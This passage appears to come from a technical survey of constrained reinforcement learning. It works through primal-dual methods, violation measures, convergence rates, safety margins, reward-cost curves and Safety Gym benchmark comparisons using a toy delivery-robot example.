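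A multiplier handles this noise better. PPO-Lagrangian changes λ in proportion to J_C − d, so overestimates and underestimates largely cancel over many rounds, although λ may still oscillate. For the other methods, the most direct remedy is to collect more data per update. Increasing each batch from 100 to 10,000 days reduces the standard error to 0.02 and shrinks the errors in P3O's final cost about tenfold.

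## Constraint violations during and after training

PPO-Lagrangian can leave the delivery robot repeating a cycle of one fast round, which costs 2 more than the limit, and two slow rounds, which each cost 1 less. Over 300 rounds these differences add up to zero, but the robot exceeds the limit in 100 of those rounds. Whether this counts as safe depends on which of four guarantees the engineer wants.

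| Guarantee | Condition | The oscillating robot |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture policy is feasible | a policy drawn at random from the whole run has an expected cost of at most 2 | met |
| The final policy is feasible | the last policy has a cost of at most 2 | met only if training stops after a slow round |
| Total violation grows slowly | the sum of positive violations, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero | broken (it stays at 2/3) |
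| Every policy is feasible | no round has a cost above 2 | broken |

If every policy produced during training is feasible, then total violation is zero, and both the mixture of those policies and the final policy are feasible. If total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the mixture is nearly feasible after enough rounds, but the final policy may still be one of the few that violate the constraint badly. Even when the final policy is feasible, earlier policies may have violated the constraint by any amount.

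### How violations cancel

Many theorems bound the signed sum Σ (J_C(π_t) − d) over the rounds t, in which rounds below the limit d offset rounds above it. Strong violation replaces each term with max(0, J_C(π_t) − d). For the oscillating robot, strong violation grows by 2 every three rounds.

Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta pointed out this cancellation in 2020. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and offsets the violation by driving overcautiously in the next. They attribute the cancellation to the oscillation of primal-dual methods, so a better proof about the same algorithm wouldn't remove it.

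The signed sum of violations is the right measure when savings on one day can offset overspending on another, as when the cost is electricity and the owner has one budget for the whole training run. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give power grids and automated anaesthesia as cases where staying under the limit at other times doesn't make up for exceeding it, because a few severe violations can cause lasting damage.

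Gains and losses in reward can cancel too. Regret is the total shortfall in reward compared with the best feasible policy, which earns the robot 7.33 per round. A fast round earns 2.67 more than that policy, and two slow rounds together earn 2.67 less than it would over two rounds, so the signed regret is also zero. The surplus from the fast round equals λ* times the violation, or 4/3 × 2. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) uses this relation for an agent that chooses among controllers. A policy can beat the best feasible one only by exceeding the budget, and then by at most λ* times the excess. A bound on strong violation therefore also limits how much poor performance the unsafe rounds can offset.

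### From a mixture to one policy

To use the mixture policy, an engineer has to store every policy from training and draw one at random. If the engineer draws a new policy for the robot each day, the robot's average cost is 2. If the engineer instead draws one policy per robot and installs it permanently, a third of the robots will drive fast every day.

When the policy is a table, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* by averaging the visit counts from the linear program instead of the policies, then converting the average into a single policy. For the robot, this policy has p = 1/3. A neural network doesn't store visit counts, so engineers usually deploy the final policy and give up the guarantee, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for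 Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*.

To make the final policy converge, most theoretical work adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + τ(H(π) + ½λ²).

The policy maximises this function and the multiplier λ minimises it. H is the policy's entropy, which is larger for more random policies, and τ sets the strength of the entropy and ½λ² terms. The entropy term gives each λ a single best policy, and the ½λ² term gives each policy a single best λ. If the policy violates the constraint by v, the best λ is v/τ. Without the ½λ² term, it would be the largest permitted value.

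Let θ be the logarithm of the robot's odds of driving fast. With a step size η, the updates that Müller and colleagues analyse become

θ ← (1 − ητ)θ + η(4 − 3λ),

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − 2)).

The factor 1 − ητ shrinks both numbers towards zero in every round, which damps the oscillation. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the oscillation halves about every 775 updates, and the robot settles at p = 0.378 and λ = 1.35.

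The final policy has a cost of 2.135, so it still breaks the limit. The multiplier λ can stay constant only if the violation equals τλ, so a smaller violation requires a smaller τ, which also reduces friction. The step size must shrink as well. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the robot's oscillation grows despite the two extra terms.

Convergence is slow because the number of updates is roughly 1/(ητ), and both η and τ must be small. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), Ding, Wei and colleagues need τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴ to bring both the shortfall in reward and the violation below ε, so the number of updates is of order 1/ε⁶.

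### Faster ways to reach a good final policy

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, start from a method called dual descent. For the current λ, an inner loop finds the best policy of the problem with the entropy term, and only then does λ change. The robot's best policy for a given λ is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(4 − 3λ)/τ)).

Without an entropy term, no value of λ makes p = 1/3 the unique optimum. With an entropy term at τ = 0.1, λ = 1.356 does, but λ has to be very accurate because an error of 0.01 changes the cost by about 0.2.

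Solving the inner problem afresh for each λ is slow. But if λ changes only a little, the previous policy is already close to the new solution. Lu and colleagues prove that one policy update is then enough to keep up, although the algorithm needs more rounds in total. If the first policy is accurate enough, K policy updates per multiplier update give a rate of 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K). The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1 and 2.75 for K = 2, and it approaches 2 as K grows. At the end, the algorithm fixes λ and computes one more policy for it, and the guarantee covers only that policy.

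The same group's earlier paper, from May 2026, uses the augmented Lagrangian, which adds the quadratic term that let APPO find the robot's best policy in two rounds. This method doesn't pull λ towards zero, so it avoids the leftover violation τλ. If the error in solving round t's policy problem shrinks as 1/t², the final policy is within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε² rounds. Each round contains many policy updates, so the total is 1/ε⁶. Lu and colleagues report that the method, with PPO as the solver, performs comparably to PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on simulated robots, so the evidence for it is more theoretical than experimental.

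The comparison below follows the October 2026 paper and ignores logarithmic factors. Every row assumes policies stored as tables, exact gradients and a strictly feasible policy. The third column shows the factor by which the number of gradient evaluations grows when ε is reduced tenfold.

| Method | Gradient evaluations | For a tenth of the error | Inner loop | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
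| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion | no | episodes of fixed length |
| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | no | one cost limit; coverage |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | yes | coverage |
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | no | none |
| The same, with an accurate first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | about 3,200 | no | none |
| The same, with the inner problem solved | 1/ε² | 100 | yes | none |

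"Coverage" means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state of an episode. A robot that always starts at its depot doesn't satisfy this. Ding and colleagues state that their method doesn't need such a start, so that entry is open to dispute. Donghao Ying, Yuhao Ding and Javad Lavaei had already reached the 1/ε² rate in 2022, using an inner loop and a coverage assumption. The October paper's main advances are that it drops this assumption and that its single-loop version is much faster than earlier single-loop methods. Its experiments are on small tabular problems.

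### Final policies without randomness

Engineers often want a final policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, because it is easier to test and debug. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) train a policy with random noise and then switch the noise off. They add the noise either to each action or, once per episode, to the policy's parameters.

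Their method regularises only the multiplier. Instead of adding an entropy term, they assume gradient domination, which means that a policy with a small gradient must be close to the best one. When gradients are estimated from samples, training the noisy policy takes between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ samples, depending on how strong a form of the assumption holds. They give 1/ε¹⁸ for an earlier method, which trains without any noise in the policy.

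Switching the noise off changes the Lagrangian by at most

(1 + λ)·L·σ·√k,

where σ is the size of the noise, k is the number of action dimensions (or of parameters, if the noise goes there) and L measures how sensitive the returns are. With λ = 4/3, L = 1, σ = 0.1 and 12 joints, the bound is 0.81. For noise in the actions, L also grows with the length of the episode. An engineer can reduce the loss by training with less noise, but the agent then explores less.

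This approach suits continuous actions such as speeds and torques. It can't help the delivery robot, because the only feasible policy without randomness is to drive slowly every day.

### Limiting total violation during training

If the violation shrinks steadily towards zero, the strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. Müller and colleagues were the first to prove this slower growth for a practical primal-dual method that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. Their bound is of order T^0.93, so the average violation per episode falls as T^(−0.07), and reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. The result matters because it shows that such a guarantee is possible. In small simulations, their regularised method achieved the slower growth, while unregularised methods did not.

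*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improved the bounds to order √T, so a tenfold reduction in the average per episode takes only 100 times as many episodes. According to Zuo and colleagues, though, this result doesn't cover the final policy. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also reaches order √T in problems described by a list of features, and its bound depends on the number of features rather than the number of states. Its multiplier update adds up only the positive estimated violations, so negative ones can't cancel them.

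Zuo and colleagues go further with FlexDOME, whose strong violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts, though it may grow logarithmically. The algorithm uses the two regularising terms and also tightens the limit by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns.

Earlier proofs for signed violation only required the margins to add up to at least as much as the errors, regardless of timing. If a robot exceeds its limit by 2 in the first episode and stays 0.5 below it in the next four, the signed sum is zero even though the first episode was unsafe. Zuo and colleagues therefore choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the learning errors, so that it covers nearly all of the error in each episode.

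FlexDOME gives up some reward to limit constraint violations. Its strong regret over T episodes is of order T^(5/6), so reducing the average reward shortfall per episode tenfold takes a million times as many episodes. The method also permits some early violations because it treats rarely tried actions as safer than the data suggest. Otherwise, the agent might never explore them.

### Margins and simulators

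A fixed margin is the simplest way to make a nearly feasible policy feasible. The designer replaces the limit d with d − κ, and if the algorithm's error is at most κ, the policy meets the true limit. Near the optimum, this lowers the reward by about λ*κ. For the robot, a margin of 0.1 lowers p from 0.333 to 0.3 and the reward from 7.33 to 7.2. The margin can't exceed 1, because even the slow route has a cost of 1.

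Ding and colleagues and Montenegro and colleagues both note that a margin can remove the final policy's violation. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also distinguishes between allowing a small violation and allowing none. One of its two main theorems uses a slightly loosened limit, and the other uses a tightened limit for strict feasibility.

Bai and colleagues showed that zero violation need not take many more samples. Their method needs about 1/ε² samples to find a policy within ε of the best reward, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier method with zero violation. But they assume a generative model, which is a simulator that can produce the next state from any state and action on request. Their guarantee also applies only to the averaged policy produced at the end of training. Violations during training do no harm in a simulator, so the method is useful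 when an accurate one exists, but it does not protect an agent that has to learn in the real world.

### Keeping every policy feasible

An agent with no prior knowledge can't be sure of avoiding violations from the first day. Suppose the robot doesn't know which of its two routes is dangerous. If it takes the left route with probability q, its expected cost is 1 + 3q if the left route is dangerous and 4 − 3q if the right one is. These costs add up to 5, so at least one of them is 2.5 or more, and every first policy breaks the limit of 2 in at least one case.

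Methods that keep every policy feasible therefore begin with a policy that the designer already knows is safe. DOPE, which Archana Bura and colleagues published in 2022, does this for problems with a modest number of states. It estimates costs at the highest values that the data allow and adds a reward bonus for exploration.

Suppose the robot knows that the slow route costs 1 and the fast route at most 10. It can safely take the fast route with probability 1/9. After 100 fast trips with an average cost of 4, the standard error is about 0.2. An upper estimate two standard errors above the average is 4.4, which allows a probability of 0.294 and leaves the reward 0.16 short of the optimum. After 10,000 fast trips, the shortfall is about 0.02. The shortfall halves each time the data quadruple, so its total over K episodes grows as √K, the same order as DOPE's regret bound. The safety guarantee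 holds only with high probability, since any upper estimate can be wrong.

### Lyapunov constraints

Yinlam Chow and colleagues (2018) borrowed a tool that control engineers use to prove that a system remains stable. Their Lyapunov function L(s) assigns a cost allowance to each state. The allowance at the start of an episode is at most d, and a new policy has to satisfy

Σ_a π(a | s)·[ C(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) L(s') ] ≤ L(s) in every state s.

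The expected immediate cost plus the discounted allowance for the next state must not exceed the current state's allowance. Applying this inequality at each step of the episode shows that the policy's cost return from the start is at most d. The condition is linear in each state's action probabilities, so the algorithm can improve the policy one state at a time.

The algorithm builds L from the cost values of a known feasible policy and spreads the unused budget over the remaining steps. If the robot makes one trip a day and starts with the slow route, the unused budget is 1. The allowance is then 2, and the first update moves p directly to 1/3.

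In longer tasks, the method can stop short of the best policy even though every policy it produces is feasible. Suppose the robot makes two trips a day under a daily cost limit of 4, and a slow trip costs 1 while a fast trip costs 4. The fast route earns 4 more reward than the slow one on the first trip but only 1 more on the second. Two slow trips leave 2 of the budget unused. Splitting this evenly lets the robot drive fast with probability 1/3 on each trip, for an average gain of 1.67 a day. Using it all on the first trip would gain 2.67, but the first update leaves no unused budget, and the next update can't transfer any from one trip to the other.

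The guarantee also requires exact cost values and constraints that hold in every state. A neural network can only approximate the values, and the algorithm can check only the states the agent visits. In large problems, Lyapunov constraints therefore make updates cautious but do not prove safety, much like CPO's worst-case bound for each update.

### Log barriers with cautious steps

The logarithmic barrier in IPO penalizes a policy as its cost approaches the limit, but a single large update can still push its cost past the limit. In *A Safe Exploration Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tingting Ni and Maryam Kamgarpour (2025) add a step size that depends on the remaining slack.

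The robot's cost never rises by more than 0.75 per unit of θ. At a cost of 1.9, the robot is 0.1 below the limit, so a step of at most 0.067 in θ uses no more than half of that margin. If every step uses at most half of the remaining margin, the robot approaches the limit without crossing it.

The method is slow because its rule depends on a reliable estimate of the slack. To measure a slack of 0.1 to within 0.05, at two standard errors, the robot needs about 6,000 days of driving for a single update. At half the slack, it needs four times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that their algorithm keeps every policy feasible with high probability and reaches a policy within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε⁶ samples. They report that this is 1/ε² times as many samples as the best comparable method needs without safety during learning. They assume a strictly feasible starting policy, smooth returns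 and a condition on the Fisher matrix F that engineers can't easily check for a large network.

### Estimation error and neural networks

The rates in the table count exact gradients, but a real agent has to estimate its costs from experience. The October 2026 paper includes a bound on how errors in the action values affect the inner loop. With the step size that its theorems use, an error of e in these values leaves an error of up to

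(2 + γ) · 2e / (1 − γ)²

in the return, however many updates follow. For γ = 0.99 this is nearly 60,000 times e. An error of 0.001 could therefore leave an error of about 60, when the reward return itself can't exceed 100. This is a worst case, and real errors partly cancel, but the theorem can't rule it out.

In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) account for estimation and exploration. For tabular policies, their method requires 1/ε⁶ episodes, down from 1/ε¹⁴ for Müller and colleagues' approach. Their analysis separates the error in estimating the returns, which shrinks with more data, from the error that remains regardless of data because the policy class can't represent the ideal update.

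Theorems that go beyond tables mostly concern log-linear policies, which compute each action's score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Even then, the features must be extremely good. To guarantee an accuracy of ε, the approximation error must be of order ε⁴ in the October 2026 paper, ε⁸ in Ding and colleagues' work and ε¹⁶ in the May 2026 paper. For ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, these are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. Most engineers train deep networks, which learn their features during training, and nobody can measure the largest error over all the states of a walking robot.

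An engineer with such a network has to test the final policy, but noise in the measured cost makes short tests unreliable. A delivery robot whose true cost is 2.1 would pass about a third of 100-day tests.

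## How much reward a cost limit takes away

If the delivery robot's owner adds a safety margin of 0.3 by setting the limit at 1.7 instead of 2, the best feasible return falls by 0.4, from 7.33 to 6.93. To find the price of any other limit, we can plot P(d), the best return that any policy can earn under the limit d. For the robot, this reward-cost curve starts at d = 1, because no policy meets a stricter limit. There the robot always drives slowly and earns 6. The curve then rises in a straight line,

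P(d) = 6 + (4/3)(d − 1),

until d = 4, where the robot always drives fast and earns 10. Beyond that point the curve is flat.

A reward-cost curve never falls as the limit loosens, because a policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The curve is also concave, as Paternain and colleagues proved by averaging visit counts, so each unit increase in the limit adds no more reward than the one before. Suppose the robot gains a third route with a reward of 9 and a cost of 2. The curve then climbs by 3 between d = 1 and d = 2, but by only 0.5 per unit between d = 2 and d = 4. If the third route instead had a reward of 7 and a cost of 2.5, the curve would not change, because a mixture of the fast and slow routes already earns 8 at that cost.

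The slope of the curve is the optimal multiplier λ*. Because the duality gap is zero, every policy π satisfies

J_R(π) − λ*(J_C(π) − d) ≤ P(d).

If π is the best policy for some other limit d′, its cost is at most d′, and so

P(d′) ≤ P(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

A straight line with slope λ* thus touches the curve at d and never passes below it. Tightening the limit by m lowers the reward by at least λ*m, and loosening it by m raises the reward by at most λ*m. Where the curve has a corner, more than one such line exists. With the 9-reward route and a limit of 2, for example, every λ* from 0.5 to 3 is optimal. Tightening that limit by 0.3 lowers the reward by 0.9, while loosening it by 0.3 raises the reward by only 0.15, so the multiplier at the end of training can be a poor guide to the effect of changing the limit.

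Concavity also depends on allowing random choices. If the owner bans them, the best return stays at 6 for every limit from 1 up to 4 and then jumps to 10.

### Imposed loss and added loss

With a limit of 2, the robot earns at most 7.33 instead of 10. No algorithm can recover this loss of 2.67 without breaking the limit. If training ends with the robot always driving slowly, it earns only 6. Better training could recover the additional loss of 1.33.

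The reward lost to the limit itself is easy to confuse with the reward lost to the algorithm, because nobody knows the best possible return at each limit for a large task. The best return anyone has achieved within the limit is only a lower bound. Comparing algorithms at the same limit can still reveal loss that an algorithm adds. When Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on PointGoal with a limit of 25, CSPO earned 23.8 and C-TRPO earned 19.3. Both stayed within the limit, so the limit can't explain the difference of 4.5.

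Added loss has several causes. A multiplier that starts too high leaves part of the budget unused, and conflicting gradients can make reward and cost updates undo each other. Training may also be too short. PPO-Lagrangian earned 21.8 on PointGoal after 10 million steps in the CSPO tests, but 16.0 after 3 million steps in tests by Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. (Other settings differed too, so training length may not account for the whole gap.)

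Poor exploration near the limit can reduce reward more than any other cause. On CarGoal1, where a simulated car drives to a series of goals among hazards, one of Moghimi and Ávila Pires's agents, trained with a limit of 0 on average cost, earned a reward of −0.1 at a cost of 2.1. Their main method earned 26.2 at a cost of 1.5. Almost the whole loss in the first result came from the learner, but an engineer who had seen only that result might have concluded that the task was impossible without collisions.

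### One policy for many budgets

Measuring a reward-cost curve usually takes a separate training run for every limit. Belouadah and colleagues did this for CSPO on PointGoal and found that CSPO stayed stable as the limit tightened, with return growing steadily and the policy recovering quickly from violations. They present the results as training curves without final values, so the test is better evidence of stability than of how much reward a stricter limit takes away.

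Moghimi and Ávila Pires train one policy that accepts the budget as an input. They call the method UCP, for utility-constrained policies. Alongside the state, the policy receives a number z that starts at −b for a budget of b and rises with every cost:

z_0 = −b, z_(t+1) = z_t + C(s_t, a_t).

The car is over budget once z is positive. If X is the total cost of an episode, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to E[ max(0, X − b) ] ≤ 0.

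A "utility" is a function applied to a total before averaging, and the general formulation allows one for both reward and cost. Here the utility counts only the excess over the budget, so episodes under the budget can't offset episodes over it. The excess is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the probability of exceeding the budget is zero. In principle, requiring a zero average therefore enforces the budget almost surely, which is also the goal of Sauté RL. Sauté RL applies the same penalty to every overrun, whereas UCP's penalty grows with the size of the overrun.

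This constraint depends on how cost is distributed, not only on its average. The steady policy (2 every day) and the erratic one (200 on one day in a hundred) have the same average cost, but with a budget of 2 their expected excesses are 0 and 1.98. UCP therefore trains a network to predict 100 quantiles of future cost. It adds z to each quantile, replaces negative results with zero and averages all 100 values. UCP then trains the policy to maximise predicted reward minus λ times this average. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and encourages some randomness.

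The right price of cost depends on the budget, so UCP keeps 31 multipliers, one for each whole number from 0 to 30. Every training episode starts with a randomly chosen budget b, and the algorithm updates the multiplier for that budget:

λ_b ← max(0, λ_b + η(average excess − ε)).

The tolerance ε is only a millionth, but without it no multiplier could ever fall, because the excess is never negative.

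UCP discounts future costs but not the costs already in z. Moghimi and Ávila Pires have no theoretical justification for this mixture, but in their tests on CarGoal1 with a budget of 0, a version that discounted both had a return of 1.0, compared with 26.2 for UCP. To keep z consistent with discounting, that version divides z by γ at every step, which inflates early costs as the episode goes on.

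UCP was trained five times per task, and each policy was tested on 1,000 episodes per budget, without retraining. The results for five of the 22 tasks are below, with return before the slash and mean cost after it.

| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 26.2 / 1.5 | 30.1 / 2.2 | 32.2 / 6.4 | 33.3 / 11.0 |
| CarGoal2 | 3.5 / 3.1 | 5.7 / 3.6 | 9.8 / 7.0 | 12.5 / 17.2 |
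| CarCircle1 | 22.2 / 0.3 | 22.3 / 0.6 | 22.5 / 2.8 | 22.6 / 8.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,027 / 0.0 | 3,036 / 4.9 | 3,045 / 14.9 | 3,054 / 25.3 |
| Ant | 3,290 / 0.9 | 3,285 / 5.7 | 3,239 / 15.7 | 3,089 / 24.8 |

On CarGoal1, the first five units of budget add 3.9 to the return, the next ten add 2.1 and the last ten add 1.1, so each extra unit tends to add less, as the theory predicts. These budgets apply to each episode, so the figures don't trace P(d) exactly. On CarGoal2, a harder version that also has costs for touching and moving vases, the return is still rising at a budget of 25.

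In CarCircle1 and HalfCheetah, raising the budget from 0 to 25 adds less than 2 per cent to the return, so there is almost no trade-off in this range. A limit takes away no reward if it is slack, as every limit above 4 is for the delivery robot, or if the safer behaviour earns more. For example, if near-collisions delayed the robot so much that the fast route earned only 5, driving slowly would be best under every feasible limit.

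Ant's return drops as its cost budget grows, although a larger budget can never lower the best attainable return. The 95 per cent intervals for budgets 0 and 25 overlap, so the drop may be noise. If it is real, the trained policy loses more reward than the limit requires. Moghimi and Ávila Pires watched the trained policies and saw robots use up the budget early by running too fast, then slow down. They suspect that the change of speed makes the running less stable.

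### The price of a thinner tail

UCP's constraint is stricter than a limit on average cost, so it should reduce reward more. To measure the difference, Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained versions of UCP that limit average cost. The comparison below is for CarGoal1 with a budget of 25.

| Constraint on | Budgets in training | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
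| Excess (UCP) | 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average | 0 to 30 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

For agents trained on many budgets, limiting the excess over budget instead of the average cost lowered the return by 0.7, or 2 per cent. It also reduced the share of episodes over budget from 36 to 9 per cent and the expected excess from about 7.6 to 0.6. If large overruns are dangerous, these reductions are well worth the lost return.

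Agents that trained only on a budget of 25 lost more reward. Limiting the excess lowered their return by 6.7, or 18 per cent, and nearly eliminated overruns. The stricter agent used only 2.9 of its 25 units on average, so excessive caution probably accounts for part of that loss. UCP avoided much of this caution, but 9 per cent of its episodes still had an overrun, which its constraint does not allow.

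### When stricter constraints raise scores

Several earlier methods imposed stricter constraints than the benchmarks required, yet scored better even when the benchmark measured only average cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires call this somewhat surprising. A stricter constraint can't raise the best attainable return, because a policy that keeps the cost of every episode within 25 also keeps the average within 25. Any improvement must therefore come from a smaller gap between the return a method achieves and the best return its constraint allows.

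One such method, which Hao Sun and colleagues proposed in 2021, ends an episode as soon as the agent has used up its budget. In Moghimi and Ávila Pires's tests, PPO with this rule earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian on ten of 16 navigation tasks, but less on all four Circle tasks. When the rule helps, it may be because the agent no longer spends training time in situations that a good policy would avoid.

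The Swimmer results show more clearly how the learning method affects reward, separately from the limit itself. At a budget of 0, limiting the average cost and limiting the excess are the same constraint, because costs are never negative. Yet an agent trained on the excess earned 161.8, while one trained on the average earned −0.5, possibly because a network can mistakenly predict negative future costs, which the excess formula replaces with zero. On CarGoal1 the two methods differed little, with returns of 9.6 for the excess and 7.5 for the average.

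UCP earned more reward than the older PPO-Lagrangian on CarGoal1, 33.3 compared with 14.8, but its stricter constraint doesn't explain the lead. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also tested a plain agent with an ordinary limit on average cost and no budget input. Like UCP, it predicted quantiles, and it learned from ten observed steps at a time instead of one. This agent earned 36.7 at a mean cost of 19.2. With its limit reduced to 5, it still earned 35.5 at a mean cost of 5.6, which is more than UCP earned at a mean cost of 11.0. On this task, the lead over PPO-Lagrangian therefore came from better learning methods, and the stricter constraint took some reward away. UCP's clear advantages over the plain agent are its thinner tail, its adjustable budget and its much better performance at a budget of 0.

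Lowering an existing method's cost limit doesn't reproduce UCP's gains either. When Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained PPO with Sauté RL on a budget of 5 instead of 25, mean cost fell on all 22 tasks, but return mostly stayed the same or fell. They count Swimmer and Walker2d as clear improvements, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap on both tasks because the runs with the looser budget varied so much.

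### Choosing the limit

A designer can use the reward-cost curve to rule out some limits. For the delivery robot, a limit below 1 is impossible to meet and a limit above 4 has no effect. Between these, the choice depends on how bad the owner judges a near-collision to be. If one near-collision is as bad as losing v units of reward, the owner should loosen the limit as long as the slope of the curve is greater than v.

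With two routes, this rule never singles out a limit of 2, just as no fixed penalty per unit of cost singles out p = 1/3. With the third route, which earns 9 at a cost of 2, the rule selects a limit of 2 for every v between 0.5 and 3. Setting the limit at a sharp corner is therefore convenient, because the owner needs only a rough idea of v.

Measured curves seldom have such sharp corners, but they can still show where a stricter limit takes away little reward. Reducing UCP's budget from 25 to 15 lowers the return by 3 per cent on CarGoal1 and by 22 per cent on CarGoal2. A designer with no strong view about collisions might accept the stricter budget on CarGoal1 but hesitate on CarGoal2.

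The steep part of a measured curve deserves more suspicion because it may reflect poor training. On CarGoal1, tightening the budget from 5 to 0 lowered UCP's return by 0.8 per unit of budget. With the tolerance ε at zero, the apparent loss was 2.7 per unit, and with ε at 0.0001 it was about 0.6. The number of multipliers matters even more. At a budget of 5, the return was 30.1 with 31 multipliers but only 0.1 with four. A designer who finds that a strict limit takes away too much reward should try to improve the training before loosening the limit.

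With several costs, the curve becomes a surface, and testing one limit at a time can mislead. Moghimi and Ávila Pires set separate budgets in CarGoal2 for hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three at 0, the agent's return was −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the return to 2.4, and raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.6. Raising both increased it to 13.3, a considerably larger gain than the two separate gains combined, but the total cost was 19.3. Setting all three budgets to 15 gave a slightly higher return, 14.2, at a total cost of 12.5.

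Measuring the curve does not give v, the value of avoiding a near-collision. If the owner could state v with confidence, a fixed penalty would often work as well as a limit. The curve also adds up costs without regard to who bears them, and here the robot's owner gets the reward while pedestrians face the near-collisions. If the pedestrians' city imposed a limit of 1.5, the owner could calculate that complying would reduce its reward by 0.67 compared with a limit of 2, but that would not determine how many near-collisions the pedestrians should have to accept.

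## Comparing the algorithms on shared benchmarks

A return of 23.8 on PointGoal is hard to interpret without results from other algorithms on the same task under the same limit. Researchers had no common set of tasks for such comparisons until 2019, when OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a suite of simulated robots for measuring how well agents stay within safety limits while they learn. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the suite and compares five algorithms on it.

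Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks: reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The robot should avoid hazards (circles on the ground that it can cross), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. Level 1 of each task has a few of these and level 2 has many, which makes 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

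The cost is 1 for every time step with an unsafe contact and 0 for every other step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe contact on 2.5 per cent of them. Ray and colleagues chose this limit for their experiments, and many later papers have kept it, but it isn't part of Safety Gym.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software linking it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They added a racing car and a four-legged "ant", tasks with camera images or several agents, and running tasks in which a faster robot earns more reward but incurs cost for its speed. They also adjusted the Point and Car robots, which had tended to shake, so scores from the two suites aren't strictly comparable.

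### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO without a constraint, Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. They ran each algorithm three times on every task. To average over tasks with different scales, they divided each result by that of unconstrained PPO. The normalised violation is

max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C of PPO − d),

so 0 means that the agent met the limit and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. For the delivery robot, an unconstrained agent always drives fast, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 4. The coin-tossing policy would therefore have a normalised return of 0.8 and a violation of 0.25.

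They also measured the cost rate, the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. The averages over all 18 tasks were as follows.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

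CPO earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but only by breaking the cost limit. On a task where PPO's cost was 75, CPO's violation of 0.59 would mean a cost of about 55, while PPO-Lagrangian's 0.03 would mean about 26. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so the simple Lagrangian methods won by their rule.

This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, though Achiam co-wrote both. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones. They also left out the safety margin that had helped CPO in 2017, so the two papers tested slightly different versions of the algorithm.

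The Lagrangian methods were only partly successful. On Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.00 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.05, although unconstrained agents had learned to walk. An agent can easily keep its cost low if it makes no progress on the task. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned the settings by hand and that the results don't show the best each method could do.

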